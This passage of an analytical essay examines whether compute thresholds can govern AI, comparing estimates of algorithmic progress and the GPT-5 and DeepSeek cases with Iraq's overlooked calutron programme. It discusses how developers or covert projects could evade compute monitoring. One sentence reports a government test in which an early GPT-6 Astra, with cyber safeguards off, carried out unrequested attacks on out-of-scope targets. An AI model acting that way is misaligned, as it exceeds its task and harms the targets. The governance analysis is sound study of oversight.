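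The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development.

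Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because nobody else could pay for the largest training runs. But he assumed more compute would keep producing better models, and acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### The rules in October 2026

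The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The count includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, so the fixed threshold covers more models each year. Some researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

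A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds.

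The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also gives a small company with a dangerous model fewer duties than a large company. Other laws depend on what a system is used for. The EU's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply regardless of training compute.

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance limits to define which chips count as advanced. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The US government has since tightened and loosened the rules more than once. Ansari points out that the controls assume officials can tell where a chip ends up and who is using it, but include no means of checking.

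There are several ways to monitor data centres. Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer rents and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, tracks the largest data centres using satellite images and public documents. The revoked American order would have required reports on any cluster of computers that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the EU threshold within 28 hours.

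According to Ansari, none of the threshold rules includes an independent way to verify the compute figure a developer reports, so a developer can avoid the rules by reporting a false one. A developer can also avoid them honestly by getting the same results with less compute.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a given level of ability takes. If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another developer matched its ability with 10²⁴ the next, efficiency rose tenfold.

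In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Their estimate became the standard figure, but most later estimates are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single ability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

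C = k log F + b

where C is a model's score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. On average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep the score constant, log F must then fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year. The logarithm is natural, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

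The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gave a rate of about 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20, and the plausible range across all three was 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several ability levels, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to train a model that good, and measures how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60-fold. The rates at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither summary is precise. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

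This measures catch-up, or how quickly others can match an ability that already exists. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leaders' output. The speed of catch-up is the more relevant measure for a government worried about dangerous abilities spreading. But the data behind the estimate often lack the first model to reach a level, because most leading companies keep their training compute secret.

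Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped write the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two unusually wasteful models were driving the result. When the author removed them, the weighted figure fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are trained more directly for the tests and use more compute when they answer. He agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up.

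According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are close behind the best models. This also suggests fast catch-up, but the finding is about the computer needed to run a model, not the compute needed to train it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements instead of comparing published models. They found that most of the improvements saved little compute, less than a factor of ten combined. The exception was the transformer, which replaced an older network called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of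 performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

By extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from the transformer and a later change in how developers balanced model size against the amount of data. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on more and more compute, and somebody with few chips would have gained far less. However, their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated to 10²³.

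In 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these studies. Its author, who had worked on the 2024 estimate, acknowledged that it wrongly assumed all companies were equally skilled at any given date, which could have made its rate up to nine times too fast. The review still puts the rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, because the 2024 estimate leaves out later stages of training.

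| Estimate | Gain per year | Method | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | Statistical model of language models from 2012 to 2023 | Gains after pre-training; differences between companies |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | Test scores against compute, using three model families | Most gains from distillation; any change in the rate with scale |
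| MIRI, 2025 | 16 or 60 times | Least compute yet used to reach each score | Models with secret compute; extra computing when a model answers |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 times, by Epoch AI's calculation | Experiments on small models | Gains after pre-training; direct evidence at large scale |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | One researcher's judgement of the other work | Anything the underlying studies miss |

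These differences matter a good deal to a regulator. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after 25 months. The same drop would take 15 months at sixfold a year, ten months at 16-fold and less than seven at 60-fold.

### Gains after, or outside, the main training run

Post-training follows pre-training and turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Since 2024 its fastest-growing part has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering. The EU and California count post-training compute, but a small amount of it has improved models as much as a large amount of extra pre-training, so a model can be much better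 than its total compute suggests.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and a user can improve the results further by running the model many times on a problem and choosing the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them imposes duties based on the compute used to answer. Ansari gives an illustrative example, not a measurement, in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that thinks for longer. The gap in the rules is still real, because using a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett reports that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few.

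In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI's review reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Because someone must build that model first, distillation helps followers much more than leaders. A compute threshold still works for the leader's training run but may miss the follower's.

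Better data may have contributed as much as any algorithm. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The review's author doubted that design changes alone could explain such a gain, because the two models are not very different. But developers have also replaced raw web pages with filtered and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about, and one supplier of such data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Monitoring chips or electricity would not detect that spending. The author was still unsure that data explained the whole gap, because studies that try to exclude distilled models also find fast progress.

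### GPT-5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming.

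Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. In its rough illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost about $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach similar performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million, or to about a ninth. These figures are not from OpenAI's accounts, and Epoch AI warns that the saving depends on which test one uses.

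The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. A monitor would have seen growth by counting OpenAI's chips, but a fall by counting the compute used to train each finished model.

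Epoch AI also says that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. By Belfield's figure for GPT-4, three times its compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. A rule that applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore miss some of the best models in the world.

The fall may have been temporary. Developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning methods about tenfold every four months, and Epoch AI expected that compute to become a large share of the total within about a year. After that, further gains would again need much bigger training runs. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but does not usually publish its training compute, so outsiders can check the forecast only against estimates.

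### DeepSeek's R1 and its disputed cost

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, and many reports put its cost at less than 6 million dollars.

That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to 5.576 million dollars at an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this left out earlier research and experiments. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it put the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at 294,000 dollars, which added about 5 per cent to the cost.

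The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the investment fund behind it had spent about 1.6 billion dollars on servers. This does not conflict with the figure of about 6 million dollars, which is the rental value of a single training run, because the company can use the servers for years, including for failed experiments and for serving customers. SemiAnalysis worked from outside the company, so its total is much less certain than the chip-hours. But anyone who wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work from scratch would need to spend far more than 6 million dollars.

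The second dispute was about distillation. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If OpenAI is right, part of R1's ability came from American compute that does not appear in DeepSeek's count. According to Epoch AI's review, a quick catch-up is unsurprising in any case if efficiency improves several times a year, and even less surprising if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

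Even allowing for both disputes, the training run was small by regulators' standards. Outside estimates put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. The chip-hours equal about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment, while the largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts. Export controls did affect DeepSeek, which adapted its methods to the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China to meet the 2022 rules.

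### Do new algorithms need compute to discover?

Defenders of compute monitoring can fairly reply that limiting compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. According to press reports summarised by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Some methods also don't help until models are large. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have done little for GPT-2. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the most valuable change they studied helped mainly at large scale.

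Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the original paper on each improvement, he estimated the total compute behind the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then estimated how many of the experiments would have fitted under various limits on compute and hardware speed.

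About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible under a very strict limit, whether a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap on hardware equal to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of GPT-2's total, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some of these nine still needed many chips at once.

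Barnett's figures could understate or overstate the compute that improvements require. They omit failed experiments and follow-up work at larger scale, so each improvement took more compute than they show. But researchers working under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and might look for different kinds of improvement. Barnett also had to leave out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. His sample contains only published ideas that worked, and these may take less compute to develop than the ideas companies keep to themselves.

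The reply may become stronger with time. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical new improvement in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100 chips. A cap at that level might slow progress, and would still be between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

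Discovering a method also takes experiments that adopting it does not, so once a paper has described an improvement, other developers can use it without repeating that work. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 improvements he listed for V3. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses V3 as an example of what a developer can do when its compute is frozen. Limits on compute are therefore more likely to slow the companies at the frontier than those copying them, unless the frontier companies keep their methods secret.

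Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. He suggests tracking the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would fail if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate, and would be far less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

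## How far the Iraqi case carries over to AI

Writers on AI treaties often look to nuclear inspections for lessons, and some discuss Iraq. The fullest account is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which he mostly researched as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He asks why the original safeguards were so poor at finding secret plants. According to the experts he cites, negotiators assumed that few countries could build a whole nuclear industry alone, that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, that no good methods of detection existed, and that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. The last assumption proved false in Iraq.

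Baker worries most about hidden sites. For AI he recommends building checks into the chips, partly because algorithms and data are "harder to track", and he accepts that this would leave some important risks uncovered. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes Iran's secret programme among its case studies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests searching for covert AI projects with methods like those once used to look for covert weapons programmes, and cites the 2004 British review that followed the failure to find such weapons in Iraq. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Lessons from the Iraq War about AI policy* (2025), is about the 2003 invasion. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the calutrons, so specialists have not had a chance to criticise the one that follows.

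### Where the two cases are alike

Before 1991 exporters often needed licences for centrifuge parts but hardly ever for magnet iron, so officials had records of Iraq's centrifuge programme but very few of its calutron programme. Compute rules create a similar gap, because developers have to report models trained above a compute threshold but usually not those trained below it, however capable they are.

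People adapt to such lists. Iraq bought graphite slightly below nuclear grade, and DeepSeek used a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet American rules. Ansari describes four ways a developer could get a powerful model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The EU and California count fine-tuning, but no rule about training can cover the computing a model does when it answers.

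Specialists dismissed calutrons because the United States had found better methods. AI experts could make a similar mistake about small training runs. They have good reason to associate progress with scale, since the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, 2024). Belfield was probably right that only the biggest companies could pay for the largest training runs. But a small group might still be able to build a model with dangerous abilities, because those abilities may soon need a much smaller run, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest.

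But advocates of compute monitoring have been more careful than the analysts of 1989. Belfield listed the developments that would weaken his proposals, and Baker wrote in 2023 that officials should update thresholds as algorithms improve. The public parts of the estimates on Iraq contain no comparable warning about other enrichment methods.

The two cases are also alike in how a forecast can go wrong. In September 1990 British analysts dated an Iraqi bomb from centrifuges alone. Someone forecasting AI could make the same error by counting chips and assuming that methods stay as they are. Take a developer with about 2,000 chips like DeepSeek's, which can do roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 57 days, and an ability that currently takes 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 33 times as much, so an analyst might expect the developer to need 33 × 57 days, or just over five years. But if the compute needed falls by a factor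 of g each year, it will fit into a single 57-day run after

t = log 33 / log g

years. For a threefold annual gain, t is 3.2 years, and for a tenfold gain it is 1.5. The analyst would have counted the chips correctly and still given a date about two to three and a half years too late.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Calutrons were a separate route to a bomb, and Iraq could have enriched uranium with them without owning a single centrifuge. Algorithms cannot replace chips in this way. Researchers sometimes express the relationship as

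E = F × A

where F is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency compared with some starting year, and E is "effective compute". If F is zero, so is E. An analyst who counted centrifuge parts learned nothing about the calutrons, but a monitor who counts chips knows one of the two factors and can at least rule out developers with hardly any. The danger is in misjudging what a given number of chips can do.

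Some improvements are more useful than others to developers with few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that do not. In its experiments, the advances that do not depend on large amounts of compute measurably improved small language models, while the benefits of the compute-dependent ones appeared as scale increased. It concludes that hardware limits are unlikely to stop the advances that work at small scale.

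Algorithms, unlike calutron plants, have no large building that someone who knew what to look for could recognise. Baker notes that enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, and he sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Training still needs a building full of chips, but it needs less and less electricity for the same result. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, somewhat less than the 175 megawatts that the substation at Tarmiya could supply. The arithmetic that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, the electricity needed falls almost fivefold a year (3 × 1.6 = 4.8). After two years, a run that once needed 130 megawatts would need about 6 for the same length of time. That is less than the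 7.4 megawatts supplied to Building 80 at Tuwaitha, a supply that inspectors noticed only when they could examine the ruins.

Knowledge of a method is also more useful in AI than it was in Iraq's calutron programme. Iraq had the published American data and most of a decade to use it, but when the war began it had eight separators running at Tarmiya, and they worked badly. A company that reads about a better way to train a model may be able to use it in its next run. Finished models are even easier to pass on. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Monitors may therefore have much less time to react to a warning than they would have had in Iraq.

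In other respects AI is easier to watch. Most developers want customers, so they release their models, and anyone can test them. DeepSeek, for example, published R1, whereas Iraq hid the uranium it had enriched in calutrons. Most companies are also not trying to deceive a monitor. If one of them finds a cheaper method, officials may miss it because their reporting forms don't cover it, and they can fix that more easily than they could have seen through Iraq's concealment.

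The Iraqi case applies more closely to models that a company keeps for its own use and to secret government projects, because outsiders cannot test either without permission. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret projects, and how governments could detect them, as open research questions.

### Warnings that do not depend on counting chips

Nuclear inspectors have rarely found secret plants by their routine work. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, Syria and North Korea it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers. AI monitors could likewise get warnings from sources other than their main measure:

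| Source of warning | Closest Iraqi counterpart | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of models | Particle samples, which can show what went on in a building whatever its owner declared | The UK AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share |
| Outside evaluators based inside companies | The inspectors who visited Tuwaitha twice a year | Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them |
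| Incident reports | The stray air attack that sent Iraqis running to empty a building at Tarmiya | The EU and California require them, mainly for models above their thresholds |
| Protected whistleblowers | The engineer who fled in May 1991 | California protects some employees of developers above its threshold |
| Reviews that look for unwatched methods | The 1982 Los Alamos report on countries that might choose calutrons | California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027 |

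Tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about, because a tester can find a dangerous ability without knowing how much compute went into the model. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. But the institute depends on companies to hand over their models, and tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

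Evaluators inside a company could see models long before release, including some that the company never sells. But Iraqi staff at Tuwaitha controlled what the inspectors saw, and an embedded evaluator who sees only what managers choose to show is in much the same position. The September promises will be more useful if evaluators can decide which systems to examine and which researchers to question.

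Insiders mattered most in Iraq, and several proposals for AI treaties rely on them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that whistleblowers could reveal what outside sensing cannot, and cites as a precedent the US programme for reporting securities fraud, created by law in 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that insiders could also expose a project that had spread its training over many small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and searching financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring. Under its plan, intelligence agencies would list the people and organisations most likely to do the forbidden research, then find out what they were working on.

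Tracking people would have suited Iraq's case, because many of the programme's scientists had trained abroad. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers into a secret project unnoticed, because so few people can advance the frontier. Iraq is a reason for caution, because officials in France and Italy reportedly never approached the Iraqis who trained there. This suggests that someone must be assigned to watch for such recruitment.

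The Iraqi case makes a weakness in the legal protections easy to see. California's rules on incidents and whistleblowers apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A researcher at a small company who finds a way to build a dangerous model with a hundredth of that compute might have no protection under this law, and the company would have no duty to report an accident with the model. Incident reports and whistleblowers are meant to catch what the compute count misses, but under these rules they would miss the same developers. A government could avoid this by protecting anyone who reports a dangerous ability, whatever the size of the training run.

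A review that looks for unwatched methods needs someone to act on it, and nobody is known to have acted on the Los Alamos report. For AI, reviewers could take one dangerous ability at a time and work out how to reach it with a tenth of the usual compute. California's annual review is narrower because it concerns the law's definitions, but it does require one department to check whether the threshold still makes sense.

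### The case for keeping compute as the main measure

Western governments were right to watch centrifuge parts, but wrong to treat the purchases they could see as the whole programme. Better algorithms are likewise a poor reason to stop counting chips.

Officials can also ask about compute before a model exists. Tests come later, and by then someone may have copied the model. Tests could also miss an unfamiliar danger, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. For both reasons, they want compute to be the trigger for stopping a training run. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but their argument also applies to milder rules.

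Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the compute threshold when a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests with less compute. If the new model needed only a quarter of the compute, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Because the tests are imprecise, they want a large safety margin.

This conflicts with the way many regulators think about thresholds. Belfield describes a threshold that rises over time, so that it applies only to a few frontier systems. That makes sense for watching the most advanced developers without burdening everyone else, but a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Since a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long, a rule could use a rising one for detailed duties, such as publishing a safety plan, and a lower, falling one for a short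 notice to the regulator.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and having a way to update it. Baker describes a similar approach to nuclear inspections. Cheap methods pick out suspicious places and expensive ones determine whether the suspicion is right, much as doctors can test pooled samples before testing individual patients. But a filter cannot flag what it does not measure, which is why the calutrons went unnoticed.

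Regulators could check for that by testing randomly chosen models below the threshold. If one in ten of those models had a dangerous ability, the chance that n tests would all miss it would be 0.9ⁿ, so 22 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such model. Baker gives 90 per cent as the IAEA's standard for detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared plants. If the tests found nothing, regulators would have a reason to trust the threshold, but only for models they could obtain.

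The alternatives to monitoring compute also have problems. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that commercial providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them, but that none was adequate against a capable state that wanted to cheat. Monitoring what people ask a model intrudes on their privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Building a new system also takes time, and Ansari notes in an earlier paper that the nuclear regime took decades and still has significant gaps.

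After Iraq, the IAEA could quickly adopt measures that its existing agreements allowed. Measures that needed each country's ratification took years longer, and some countries still have not accepted them. Baker concludes that the first AI rules should include flexible powers, even if they are incomplete. The EU has done this to some extent by letting the Commission change the compute threshold without a new act of Parliament.

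### The risk of seeing hidden progress everywhere

By 2002 many American analysts had taken the lesson of 1991 too far and treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Officials who learn that algorithms can compensate for a shortage of chips could make the same mistake. They might conclude that a rival country with few chips must have a secret method, and counting its chips again would not change their minds.

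A country under suspicion would find it hard to clear itself. Barnett points out that it would have to convince its rivals that its military data centres held no untracked chips and that it had no classified research programme. It also could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Iraq had this problem after 1991, when it secretly destroyed weapons and then could not show that they were gone. A government that wants others to believe it has deleted a model should at least invite witnesses to the deletion.

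International inspections could help, but only if countries carry them out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no member has ever used this power. It may deter some cheating, but it has not yet cleared anyone who was falsely accused.

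Analysts can guard against the error themselves by writing down, before they search, what they would expect to see if a rival had a much better method, such as high scores from few chips, unusually low prices, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. If none of these signs appears, they should be less suspicious, though perhaps only slightly. They should also look for an ordinary explanation of anything odd. A large order of chips may be for serving customers, just as Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets.

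Worst-case estimates need particular care, as the leaked 1991 estimate of Iraq's enriched uranium showed. An analyst who always uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress will expect dangerous models almost everywhere, and should tell a minister that this estimate is a worst case.

### What one case can support

Iraq ran a large programme that went unnoticed although several governments were looking for one. The case shows that monitoring can miss a large programme, but not how often it does. People study Iraq because monitoring failed there, and a country that gave up because it could not buy what it needed would attract much less attention.

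Baker cites a count of seven countries that sought nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Iraq is the only one of the seven known to have relied mainly on a method that foreign analysts had dismissed. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such programmes that rely on a dismissed method would run from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The sites that surprised governments in Iran, Syria and North Korea used centrifuges or a reactor. Analysts knew those methods well but still had trouble finding the buildings or working out what they were for.

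The record of the stronger system built after 1991 is just as hard to interpret. Baker found no known major failure in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. But hardly any country has tried to build a bomb while the protocol was in force there, so the system has had few real tests. AI monitoring is newer still, and a few years without a known failure would be little evidence of how well it works.

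The Iraqi case is also weak evidence about whether a neglected method works well. Calutrons performed badly, and the analysts who thought them a poor way to make bomb material were largely right. The evidence that cheaper training can produce strong models comes from AI models that developers have released and outsiders have tested. A government deciding how much to spend on watching algorithms should rely on that evidence first, and use Iraq mainly for ideas about how a monitoring system can miss things.
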